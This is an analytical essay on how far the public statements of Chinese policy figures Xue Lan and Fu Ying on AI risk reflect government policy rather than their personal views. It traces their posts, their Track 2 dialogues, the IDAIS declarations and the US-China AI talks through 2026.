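# Xue Lan and Fu Ying on AI risk: government thinking or personal views?

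## Who Xue Lan and Fu Ying are and what "semi-official" means

Xue Lan is a Chinese scholar of public policy. He heads two institutions at Tsinghua University in Beijing and chairs a committee that advises China's Ministry of Science and Technology on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Fu Ying is a retired diplomat and former vice minister of foreign affairs, now founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Both talk publicly about the dangers of advanced AI and are among the Chinese voices foreigners hear most on the subject. "Semi-official" describes people who, like Xue and Fu, hold no post that lets them speak for the government but have advisory, party or career ties to the state.

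Governments and AI laboratories have to decide how much weight to give Xue's and Fu's words. Suppose Fu told a conference that China could accept some limit on military AI. A foreign ministry that took this for an offer might start bargaining over a promise nobody in Beijing had made. If it took the remark for a retired person's opinion, it might miss the first sign of a change in policy. An AI laboratory faces a smaller version of this problem when deciding whether to send staff to a closed meeting with Xue or Fu, and how to interpret what the staff hear there.

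Official speech is easier to identify than semi-official speech. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on China and the United States to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang was talking to two private Americans, a think-tank trustee and a newspaper columnist, but the remark was still official because its authority came from his post. An assessment of Xue and Fu should therefore also start with their posts.

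### Fu Ying's career

Fu joined the foreign ministry in 1978 and worked mostly on Asia. According to CISS's *FU Ying*, she became ambassador to the Philippines in 1998, ran the ministry's Asian department from 2000, and then served as ambassador to Australia and the United Kingdom. She was vice minister from 2010 to 2013 (CISS gives 2009 as the start). From 2013 to 2018 she chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She was also the legislature's spokesperson, so delivering official messages to the press was part of her job.

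Fu Ying's time in office overlapped with her think-tank work. China-US Focus's *Fu Ying*, an author page, accurately calls her a "former Vice Minister", but Paris Peace Forum's *Fu Ying* records that she remained vice-chair of the same parliamentary committee until 2023, and CISS opened in November 2018. She therefore held a state post when she led the drafting of the AI principles in 2019, but she does not hold one now.

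CISS is hard to classify too. It is part of the university but runs mainly on donations, according to its *Support Us*. Elsewhere CISS says it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors", a franker statement of purpose than most Western think tanks would publish online. In March 2025 a vice minister from the Communist Party's International Department, which handles the Party's foreign relations, gave the keynote at the centre's annual forum, according to CUSEF (2025), a Hong Kong foundation that supported the event. Da Wei, a professor of international relations, directs the centre.

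### Xue Lan's career

Xue came to the subject as an academic. He took a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. He was dean of its School of Public Policy and Management from 2008 to 2018. Since September 2018, according to *薛瀾*, his entry in the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, he has been dean of Schwarzman College, which runs a master's programme for mostly foreign students. He also heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which has sent the government recommendations on domestic AI rules and organises international conferences. None of his published biographies lists a post running a government department.

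His clearest link to AI policy is the national expert committee on the governance of new-generation AI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, wrote that Xue "was" its chair, but Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), a biography dated July, still lists him as chair. Another member is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. The committee advises the science ministry and has no power to regulate, but its work can be hard to separate from the ministry's. Singer and colleagues, for example, credit the 2021 ethical norms for AI to the committee in one passage and to the ministry in another.

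Abroad, Xue is a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon, and a member of an advisory board of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The UN has twice appointed him to its Committee of Experts on Public Administration, and his current term runs to July 2029. Tsinghua University says he serves "in his personal capacity", so he does not represent China on the committee.

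CISS's *XUE Lan* (2020) lists Xue on the academic committee of Fu's centre, so a foreign listener should be slow to count agreement between them as two independent signals.

### What a State Council counsellor does

Several biographies also call Xue a "Counsellor of the State Council", China's cabinet. A counsellor (国务院参事) is an adviser appointed by the premier. Counsellors belong to the Counsellors' Office, which NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) shows among the bodies under the State Council. The English title is easily confused with "State Councillor" (国务委员), a senior cabinet member who shares work with the vice premiers.

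Premier Li Keqiang outlined the job when he presented certificates to eleven new counsellors in August 2020. He asked them to investigate matters such as employment, health care and care for the elderly, report realistically, and propose workable solutions, according to the State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020). Li also tied the counsellor system to the Party's "united front", its long-running effort to win the cooperation of influential people outside its own ranks. The head of the Party department that runs this effort attended the ceremony. In another round, the news site Huanqiu reported, the six appointees included a former deputy head of the national planning agency, an agricultural economist, a philosopher and a Tsinghua professor of international relations.

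The Inner Mongolia government's *内蒙古自治区人民政府办公厅关于印发自治区人民政府参事工作暂行办法的通知* (2019) applies the national regulation to the region's counsellors. It favours people from outside the Communist Party, though experts who are members may also serve. All counsellors must support the Party's leadership. They must be between 55 and 65 when first appointed and may not serve past 70.

It is unclear whether Xue still has the title. Schwarzman College's *薛 澜* (2022) includes it, and so does Caixin's *Xue Lan 薛澜*, a speaker biography for a 2024 forum. An undated Brookings page also lists it. Two later biographies omit it: SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025), from a Singapore conference on AI, and the Fudan one from July 2026.

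Those omissions are weak evidence that Xue is no longer a counsellor. The Singapore biography follows the one CISS posted in 2020 quite closely, even listing the same obscure advisory committees, so someone may have reused an old text. Fudan's is a short note that also leaves out Brookings and the UN. Xue turned 67 in June 2026, so he could still be serving if the national age limit matches Inner Mongolia's. He was a counsellor in 2022, apparently still was in 2024, and may be one now. Whether he still holds the post makes little difference to how his public statements should be judged, because a counsellor advises the government but does not speak for it.

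### Why Chinese professors advise the government

In China, a university post puts little distance between a scholar and the state. By law, a public university's Party committee leads it, and the president manages it under that leadership. In December 2023 the State Council named Li Luming president of Tsinghua "at the vice ministerial level", as Xinhua reported in *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2023). Fu held the same rank at the foreign ministry. Singer and colleagues add that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones.

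The same closeness lets scholars influence policy. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China, since they have technical knowledge and foreign experience and often advise senior leaders. Xue was advising leaders well before AI safety became a diplomatic subject. In January 2014 he went to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, to comment on the draft of the premier's annual report on the government's work. According to Tsinghua University's *Premier LI Keqiang Consulted with Dean XUE Lan on Government Work* (2014), he argued for stronger social regulation and for pay reform in education and medicine. He has also published papers on the rise of think tanks in China.

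So advising the government does not make a Chinese professor its mouthpiece. Nor does a professorship make the adviser a free agent.

### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outsiders, and Track 2 talks include only experts and former officials. People in Track 2 talks can explore ideas that no government has approved, but they cannot commit anyone to anything.

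Most of what foreigners hear from Fu and Xue in closed meetings is said in Track 2 dialogues. CISS uses that label for its AI dialogue with Brookings, which began in October 2019. The label also fits the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and foreign experts have signed joint statements on extreme risks since 2023. It didn't quite fit the Brookings talks at first, because the chair of CISS was still an officer of the legislature when they began.

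CISS notes that the Chinese and American leaders agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. If this official channel works, Beijing will have less need for professors to carry messages to Washington, though it may still use them to try out ideas first.

### Three ways to read a statement

When Xue or Fu warns in a speech that people could lose control of advanced AI and calls for international cooperation, that could be a message the government wants delivered. Fu's long career in official communication and her centre's stated purpose make this plausible. Using an unofficial speaker rather than a minister also lets the government disown what was said.

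The speech could also be an attempt to influence policy. Singer and colleagues call both of them "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea inside a political system until those in power adopt it. On this reading, the speech is partly meant for officials in Beijing, even when the audience is in Paris or New York.

Or it could be a personal opinion that the speaker sincerely holds and can voice freely within limits the Party tolerates. Those limits are mostly unwritten. The loyalty condition in Inner Mongolia's rules for counsellors is a rare written one.

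Each reading leads one to expect something different.

| | Message for the government | Attempt to move policy | Personal opinion within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Close to summits and official initiatives | Before a decision, while officials are still undecided | Follows invitations, new research and AI news |
| Wording | Set official phrases, sometimes word for word | Official phrases around a new and specific proposal | The speaker's own vocabulary and examples |
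| Disagreement with policy | Almost none, except when floating an idea the government can disown | Presents policy as unfinished, seldom as wrong | Some, mostly on details, with silence on forbidden subjects |
| Different audiences | Foreigners are the main audience | The most detailed version goes to Chinese officials | Much the same everywhere, apart from tact |

Official wording and timing are among the weaker of these signs. Wang Yi said in October 2026 that AI development should be "inclusive, beneficial, for the positive and for good". If Fu used that phrase, she could be passing on a government message, but she could equally be speaking from habit after 35 years in the foreign ministry. Timing is weak evidence because conference organisers also schedule panels around summits, so a speaker with purely personal views will appear in the same weeks as one with instructions.

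Open disagreement with current policy is more informative, because a government rarely asks a messenger to contradict it. Such disagreement counts against the first reading, unless the government is using the speaker to test reactions to a policy change. Silence is harder to interpret because all three readings allow for it.

Comparing what Xue and Fu say to different audiences ought to be the best test of whether they are expressing government thinking or personal views. But much of the evidence isn't public, because counsellors and expert committees can advise the government in private. If Xue pressed officials harder in a memo than he does in a public talk in Paris, outsiders would probably never know, and the public record would make him look more like a messenger or a commentator than he is.

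The readings can also be true together. Fu may fully believe an article she writes about AI risk and hope it shifts opinion in the foreign ministry, while officials there welcome it because it makes China look responsible. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that China presented in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, seems to have grown out of a similar mix of motives. Singer and colleagues judge that the experts it promotes appear genuinely worried about catastrophe, while the government probably supports the network mainly to take part in global discussions.

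## What they have said in public, compared with official statements

When Xue or Fu warns about AI, foreigners tend to ask whether the Chinese government agrees. Officials have often already said much the same thing.

### Where the talk of human control came from

The State Council already asked for "controllable" technology in its 2017 plan for developing AI. In 2019 the national expert committee that Xue chairs listed "security and controllability" among eight principles. The committee was more specific in its 2021 ethical norms, writing that people should be able to shut down an AI system at any time and that AI should always be under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The foreign ministry used that last phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. President Xi (2026) also used it in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech at the World AI Conference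 in Shanghai on 17 July.

The dates allow for Xue having originated the phrase the president later used, but the science ministry was also involved in the norms, and the idea was in government documents before Xue's committee existed. The phrase therefore can't show who speaks for whom. When Xue (2026) proposed it as a basic principle for all countries in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, an October article for the news app of Shandong's state broadcaster, he was quoting both the president and his own committee.

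Chinese officials were also giving blunter warnings by 2023. In July of that year, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI chose the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are better evidence of what Chinese officials can say than of what they usually say.

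### Fu Ying says "China" for policy and "I" for memories

In December 2019, Fu (2019) wrote in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* that "super smart" AI was still far off. She worried more about China and the United States, the two countries leading the field. She wrote that they should take more responsibility than others for thinking ahead, and that they first had to decide whether to work together or become enemies. Almost seven years later, Xinhua reported that Wang Yi, the foreign minister, had told American visitors that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to govern AI well.

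Much of the 2019 article explains Chinese policy to foreigners. Fu lists the eight principles of Xue's committee, but not the ones she had helped to draft that year. She also defends the 2017 plan, arguing that Americans had misread it because China wanted to become a major centre of innovation and had never said it wanted to be the only one. She never writes "I". Her "we" first means humanity and later means the Chinese state, as when she advises that "when we release major domestic documents", good translations should go with them. Fu was then still an officer of the legislature.

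Fu Ying's remarks at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025 are known mainly from an edited summary, CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), so the wording may not be exactly hers. Asked how the Chinese see AI risk, she described two levels of risk. The first comes from using AI in areas such as finance, health care and city management, and the second from developing the technology itself, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most tasks. For both levels, her evidence was largely a list of government actions, such as issuing the 2023 Initiative and signing the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the first AI safety summit.

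Fu then added "geopolitical interference" as a third level of concern, and blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress. This was a politically safe criticism. Three weeks earlier, according to MIRI, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about "reckless competition" between countries.

In most of the Paris summary, the subject is "China" or 中方 ("the Chinese side"), the term Chinese diplomats use for their own government. The clearest exception is where Fu recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in Beijing in 2019 that people could control AI if China and the United States worked together, but that the machines would be more likely to win if countries used AI against each other.

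Fu Ying sounds more or less confident depending on the version of her remarks, so a foreign analyst would be unwise to infer much from one English verb. In the Chinese text, CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), she says humanity "should be able" to control the machines. The English summary reads "we'll find a way". Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, a report for the *South China Morning Post*, quotes her as saying that the two countries "can always find a way".

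In September 2026, after Fu Ying had spoken, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, made a similar point. He said China and the United States had no choice but to cooperate on AI because it concerned humanity's future and even its survival, according to Chen and Jiang (2026), in *傅聪答凤凰：事关人类生存，中美必须在AI问题上合作*. Many people had said this by then, so his remark is weak evidence that the ministry took the idea from her.

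On one subject in Paris, open-source AI, Fu argued a case instead of describing policy. She defended open models, which outsiders can download and inspect, because more people can find their security flaws. She was more worried about large companies whose models are completely closed. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, replied that bad actors could misuse open models, though he accepted that openness makes problems easier to spot. Fu attributed her view to Chinese academics and companies and did not mention the government, but the government held it too. The 2023 Initiative had called for sharing AI on open-source terms, and Xi encouraged open source again in 2026.

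Fu wrote that the American secretary of state was courteous at the 2026 Munich Security Conference but that his message to Europe was unchanged (*Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference*, 2026). *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, a recent long article by Fu on AI, is undated but cites documents from September 2025. Most of it discusses a book on AI that Kissinger and Schmidt wrote with Daniel Huttenlocher of MIT.

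Fu writes "I" four times in that article, not counting a quotation from Descartes. Three of these concern the 2019 meeting with Kissinger, and the fourth concerns an old job in Rome, where she found the sights with a paper map. She attributes most of the frightening ideas to other people, citing Kissinger and his co-authors on AI weapons and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on machines that might come to control people. When she discusses policy, she writes "China" instead of "I", and describes China as guided by "President Xi Jinping's Thought on Diplomacy".

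Fu also reuses, with slight changes, a passage from 2019 about how neither country can monopolise technological progress. In 2019 she wrote that "general progress" would suffer if cooperation failed, and now she writes that "humanity" would. She seems to have worked from her own earlier writing, but we can't tell from this whether anyone in the ministry read the draft.

### Xue Lan in Washington and at home

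Xue argues more in his own terms than Fu does and adapts more to his audience. On 30 April 2026 he joined a Capitol Hill panel, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, on existential risks from AI. According to the transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he said international efforts were "fragmented" because people cannot see the risks clearly in advance, the technology changes faster than the rules, and geopolitics divides the main AI countries.

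Asked about China, Xue said regulators there act quickly with imperfect rules and fix them later. He said the resulting system "still has weaknesses and problems", though it had supported AI development in a balanced way. His own institute put the transcript online two weeks later, so he presumably did not expect the admission to get him into trouble.

Xue also told Sanders that the US-China AI race was an "inaccurate narrative". He argued that a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries ahead, so the real race was among companies, to offer better models with less risk to society. Five weeks later, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should not become "an arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Fu had already made a similar point in 2019, when she denied that China saw technology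 as a platform for strategic rivalry. Xue's argument about disruptive invention seems to be his own.

Xue's emphasis was different when he wrote for Chinese readers. In Washington he had named geopolitics as an obstacle without blaming anyone. In his October article, he accused technologically leading countries of using the language of governance to disguise a technology blockade, and he borrowed Xi's complaint about stretching the concept of national security (泛化国家安全概念). He also wrote that China and the United States are the only two countries able to build every layer of AI technology, and that competition between great powers is getting worse.

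Xue also spoke differently about China. In a July interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, he said no other country was as proactive in guiding AI, and he did not repeat the remark about weaknesses. Some of this is ordinary tact, since a senator's guest doesn't usually attack American policy at a hearing, and Chinese professors don't usually list Chinese regulators' failings in *People's Daily*.

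The complaint about fragmentation stayed the same in both languages. In October Xue wrote that no international mechanism had worked well so far. He described the UN as good at listening but short of resources, and he doubted its procedures could keep up with AI. His remedy relied partly on the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in Shanghai in July. He wanted countries to recognise each other's safety tests, and he wanted the new body's first working groups to cover weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure, and loss of control.

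In the same article, Xue predicted that a system for sharing information about risks from frontier models would be a priority in the first round of US-China government talks. He may have had inside knowledge, or he may have phrased a proposal as a forecast, which would let an adviser lobby both governments at once.

Xue Lan's most academic text of 2026 is a speech against "technological determinism", the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) compared today's language models to the engines of early cars. Cheaper cars mattered, but so did roads, petrol stations, loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws. AI lacks many of the equivalents. He said officials in California had told him that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long-distance routes but that drivers' unions would keep them off the road.

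Xue said that outside a few sectors, AI had brought much anticipation and "little tangible progress". He was more sober than Xi, who in a speech that month valued the core of China's "smart economy" at over a trillion yuan. Yet Xue's conclusion, that countries should now concentrate on putting AI to use, fits the government's "AI Plus" programme for spreading the technology through the economy. He reached it through academic reasoning and used very little of the foreign ministry's vocabulary.

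### Loss of control and the call for a pause

In the summer of 2026, Xi, Xue and the foreign ministry all addressed the same questions within about three months, so their statements can be compared more closely.

| | Loss of control | Slowing or pausing | AI that improves itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, 17 July | Measures to prevent it need constant refinement | Not raised; AI should gallop "with both speed and stability" | Not raised |
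| Xue, late July | The most concerning kind of risk | More people in the industry are asking about a pause; he takes no side | A stage "that must be avoided" if humans drop out |
| Foreign ministry, 14 September | Not raised | Answers calls to slow down by criticising "fear-mongering" | Not raised |
| Xue, 8 October | A topic for urgent technical cooperation | Cites an American call for a pause as a sign of concern | Not raised |

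Xue's July remarks come from the *People's Daily* interview, which Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through* (2026) translates in full. He sorted AI risks into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. This went a step further than President Xi, who had mentioned loss of control without ranking it.

Later in the interview, Xue introduced as "My own view" the claim that humanity must keep ultimate control over AI, which was close to the official position that month. His use of the first person, like Fu's, is therefore not a sign of independence. His remark that AI may become an "extraordinarily powerful partner" is more plausibly a personal opinion, since Xi had called AI a "trusted tool", but no policy depends on this difference in wording.

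Xue then said that more people in the industry were asking whether to "hit the pause button". When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer. He instead described AI repeatedly improving itself with no human engineers involved, so that nobody could know how capable it might become, and said this must be avoided.

Taken literally, that would mean limits on some kinds of AI research in both Chinese and American laboratories, though Xue did not draw this conclusion. In September the standards body TC260 also wrote about AI improving itself and asked for "attention and vigilance", MIRI reports. Xue had made the stronger statement several weeks earlier, but TC260 probably didn't get the idea from his interview, because a long technical document takes months to write.

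On 14 September the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to calls over the preceding weekend from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI for AI companies to slow frontier development. He said fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

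Guo's complaint about "fear-mongering" may have been a response to the claim that China is the threat as much as to the claim that AI is, though the word sounds like a dismissal of AI risk itself. In Xinhua's Chinese report, he objects to spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), and Amodei had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Guo did not say outright that China refuses to slow down, but he called for more "open and inclusive development", and Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reasonably took the reply as a refusal. That same weekend, China's minister of state security published an essay naming six main risks from AI, including a risk to the political regime. Officials were evidently willing to discuss the dangers of AI, but not to accept a proposal to slow down from these people.

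In July, the ministry had not yet replied to the three executives, so Xue had no official reply to follow or defy. By October, the ministry had replied. Xue still mentioned Amodei's call and treated it as a sign of growing international concern about loss of control, a kinder description than Guo's. But he didn't support a pause, and he used the call to argue that China was offering safety governance while others were cutting back.

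The least plausible reading of this episode is that Xue was simply relaying a government message. Xi's speech made loss of control a safe topic, and Xue then ranked it first and added a warning about self-improvement that Xi had not given. He stopped short of the one proposal that would have committed China to something. The Party's own newspaper, *People's Daily*, printed all of it, so its editors found these views acceptable, but that doesn't show that the government holds them.

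### Why the lack of disagreement proves little

Neither Xue nor Fu clearly opposes a Chinese policy in any of these texts. Fu comes closest in her 2019 advice about translations, and Xue in the "weaknesses" he admitted to Sanders and his doubts about the UN, whose role Chinese officials regularly praise. But Xue still gave the UN the main role in helping poorer countries build their AI skills, and he told *People's Daily* that China's new organisation was not meant to replace the UN.

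Fu may agree with all of China's AI policy, or she may object to some of it only in private. The public record would look the same either way, because a former vice minister who attacked the ministry in a foreign newspaper would risk losing the access that gives her influence. If Xue and Fu are "policy entrepreneurs", as Singer and colleagues see them, they would also have a tactical reason to keep objections private, since officials are easier to persuade when nobody has embarrassed them.

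The public statements of Zeng Yi, another member of Xue's committee, give some idea of how much a Chinese expert can say without penalty. Zeng signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In July 2026, he told a forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, which put the sentence in its headline (*AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026).

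So advisers can say more about danger than Xue's and Fu's articles and interviews suggest. Xue and Fu may be cautious because of what they believe, or because of the posts they have held. Zeng is an AI scientist, and foreigners are less likely to mistake his opinions than theirs for an offer from the Chinese government. He also signed the pause letter three years before the foreign ministry's reply to Amodei, Altman and Musk, so his case can't show whether an adviser could safely endorse a pause today.

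## What the unofficial dialogues produced and what governments took up

Xue and Fu also talk to foreigners in closed meetings, and most of what they say there stays private. But the organisers publish glossaries, joint statements and lists of signatories. Outsiders can search these for positions that Xue and Fu avoid in their articles, and for ideas that the Chinese and American governments later adopted.

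### The Brookings–CISS dialogue

CISS and the Brookings Institution have held a dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who headed the American team in January 2025, said the two sides had met 11 times under two American presidents, in third countries or online during the pandemic (Xu, 2025, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*).

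The main published result is a shared vocabulary. The two teams published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count three reports on terminology by June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, said that comparing definitions helped the teams see where their ideas of risk differed. Suppose Chinese officials used "loss of control" for any serious malfunction, while Americans used it only for a system that nobody could shut down. A warning from Beijing might then alarm Washington about a fault that engineers were already repairing.

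The 14th round brought over 40 people to Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, and its agenda included clarifying "loss of control". Participants also discussed misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups, and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi mentioned loss of control in his Shanghai speech five months later, but he probably didn't need the Munich meeting to prompt him, because Chinese officials had been talking about stop buttons since 2023.

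Fu chairs the centre that hosts the Chinese side, but the public face of the dialogue is now her deputy, Xiao Qian, who discussed it on stage with an American participant at a UN conference in Geneva in summer 2026. The centre's notice about the Munich round names no participants, but Fu may well have been there, since she wrote about the Munich Security Conference, which opened the day after the round ended.

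The notice doesn't name a funder either. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire who founded the Minderoo Foundation, spoke at the dialogue's public event in January 2025, which suggests a possible donor but doesn't prove one.

No public account of the dialogue mentions Xue, though he might seem an obvious member as a Brookings fellow who also sits on the academic committee of CISS. He is also not among the five researchers who drew on the dialogue for the centre's June 2026 report. He could have joined a round unannounced. The closed meetings he is known to attend are those of IDAIS.

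CISS has a smaller dialogue with Europeans. It held four meetings in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts. In one exercise, the participants considered what might happen if a military AI system misidentified a civilian ship. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026), they recommended inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers. This would bring the talks closer to Track 1.5.

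In the same document, CISS says it does research commissioned by the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. Its experts can therefore take ideas from a dialogue to officials who did not attend.

### What "total deniability" means for a listener

R. David Edelman, a former American official who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for seven years, explained its purpose in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, he said, so they rely on outsiders to explore where the two countries' policies might overlap. Governments keep "total deniability", he said, and can use the results or walk away. He thought unofficial talks could offer better ideas than official ones, but never better access.

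This makes it hard to trace where a participant's ideas come from. An idea that Xiao raises in Munich might come from the foreign ministry, a colleague or her own reading, and she doesn't have to say which. An American who hears it can reasonably conclude that Xiao thinks the subject is safe to discuss, and can prepare a reply in case a Chinese official brings it up later.

Participants sometimes say openly that their position differs from the government's. At the January 2025 event, Xiao said that the government might not be ready to discuss AI risks very directly, but that academics and think tanks "should go ahead". She was more critical in September 2026, when she wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new official talks on AI, and that this was leaving the United States to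 shape much of the discussion.

That is a plainer complaint about Chinese policy than either Fu or Xue has made in public, and CISS put it on its own website. Someone who was only relaying the government's position would be unlikely to point out that the government had not worked one out. Xiao's article suggests that people at Fu's centre have some room to criticise, though it does not prove what Fu thinks.

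### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started IDAIS in 2023. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings, and each ends with a joint statement. Attending a meeting does not mean signing its statement, and the organisers' page, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, is clearer about who signed than about who attended.

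| Meeting | What the signatories asked for | Xue | Fu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks | Did not sign; no mention of attendance | Did not sign; no mention of attendance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI that can copy or improve itself on its own, seek power, deceive its makers, or help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Attended and signed | Signed; no mention of attendance |
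| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency agreements, stronger safety guarantees from developers, research on verification | Attended and signed | Signed; no mention of attendance |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks before and after release, "red lines" that others can verify | Attended and signed | Attended and signed |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Unclear | Unclear |

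*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement by the research group FAR.AI, is the source for Xue's presence in Venice. For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders and refers to "numerous other" researchers, but does not mention Xue or Fu in the text.

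The Beijing statement helps to explain Xue's warning in July 2026 that people must not let AI improve itself without human involvement. He had signed its call for a ban on systems that do this more than two years earlier.

Fu's signature is more surprising. In her articles she mostly leaves alarming claims to others, but in March 2024 she signed a proposal to prohibit whole classes of AI. None of her articles or speeches goes as far, and the foreign ministry has not endorsed anything similar.

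Signing a joint text is weaker evidence of a person's views than writing one, because people accept sentences they would not have chosen. Signing also does not show distance from the state. The Shanghai signatories included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, and a senior official of Singapore's technology regulator had signed in Venice. The organisers list Xue with his Tsinghua posts and Fu with no title, but they list a few others without titles too, so this may only be formatting.

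Chinese officials knew about the proposed bans because the scientists presented them to senior officials on the second day in Beijing. The organisers said the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but organisers tend to report a warm welcome, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. Still, Fu and Xue later signed two more statements, and the scientists met senior Chinese officials again after the Shanghai meeting. If the first signature had caused serious trouble, Fu and Xue would probably have been more careful afterwards.

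The signatories in London wanted certain levels of hacking ability to trigger tests and a delayed release, under rules set by legal agreement rather than voluntary promises. They considered delay particularly important for open models, because developers cannot recall them once released. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It is unclear whether Fu signed. She had defended open models in Paris a year earlier, so signing would mean she had changed her mind or saw room for exceptions.

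### From the dialogues to official talks

Officials have little reason to credit unofficial talks, since doing so would undermine deniability, so the lack of acknowledgement is weak evidence that the talks had no effect. Overlap between the topics experts discussed and those governments took up is also weak evidence of influence, because both groups were watching the same technology.

The first US-China government talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, calls them a "cautious but meaningful step" in the centre's June 2026 report and does not credit any unofficial dialogue. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to hold such talks, which is enough to explain why they happened.

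The experts' work did not make the Geneva talks go smoothly either. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called them "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The Brookings–CISS dialogue had begun more than four years earlier, but its glossary appeared only three months after the talks.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is closer to the subject of the Brookings–CISS dialogue, which Kahl described as a search for agreement on the limits of AI in national security, but Sun doesn't credit the dialogue with this result either. The agreement didn't require either leader to give up anything he was known to want. The United States had already made human control its nuclear policy in 2022, and Chinese documents had called for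 human control of AI in general since 2021.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open an official dialogue on AI. CISS mentioned the agreement and its own 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue in the same paragraph, but didn't say that one had led to the other. Edelman and Hass didn't take credit for the agreement, though they had an obvious interest in doing so. They talked about shared vulnerability, especially to AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.

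The case that governments took up an idea from the unofficial dialogues is strongest for the AI incident channel of September 2026. Before Trump's May visit, Xiao wrote that the two countries could strengthen communication about major AI incidents. On 3 September she proposed "AI emergency contact points" between government agencies. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Six days later the governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

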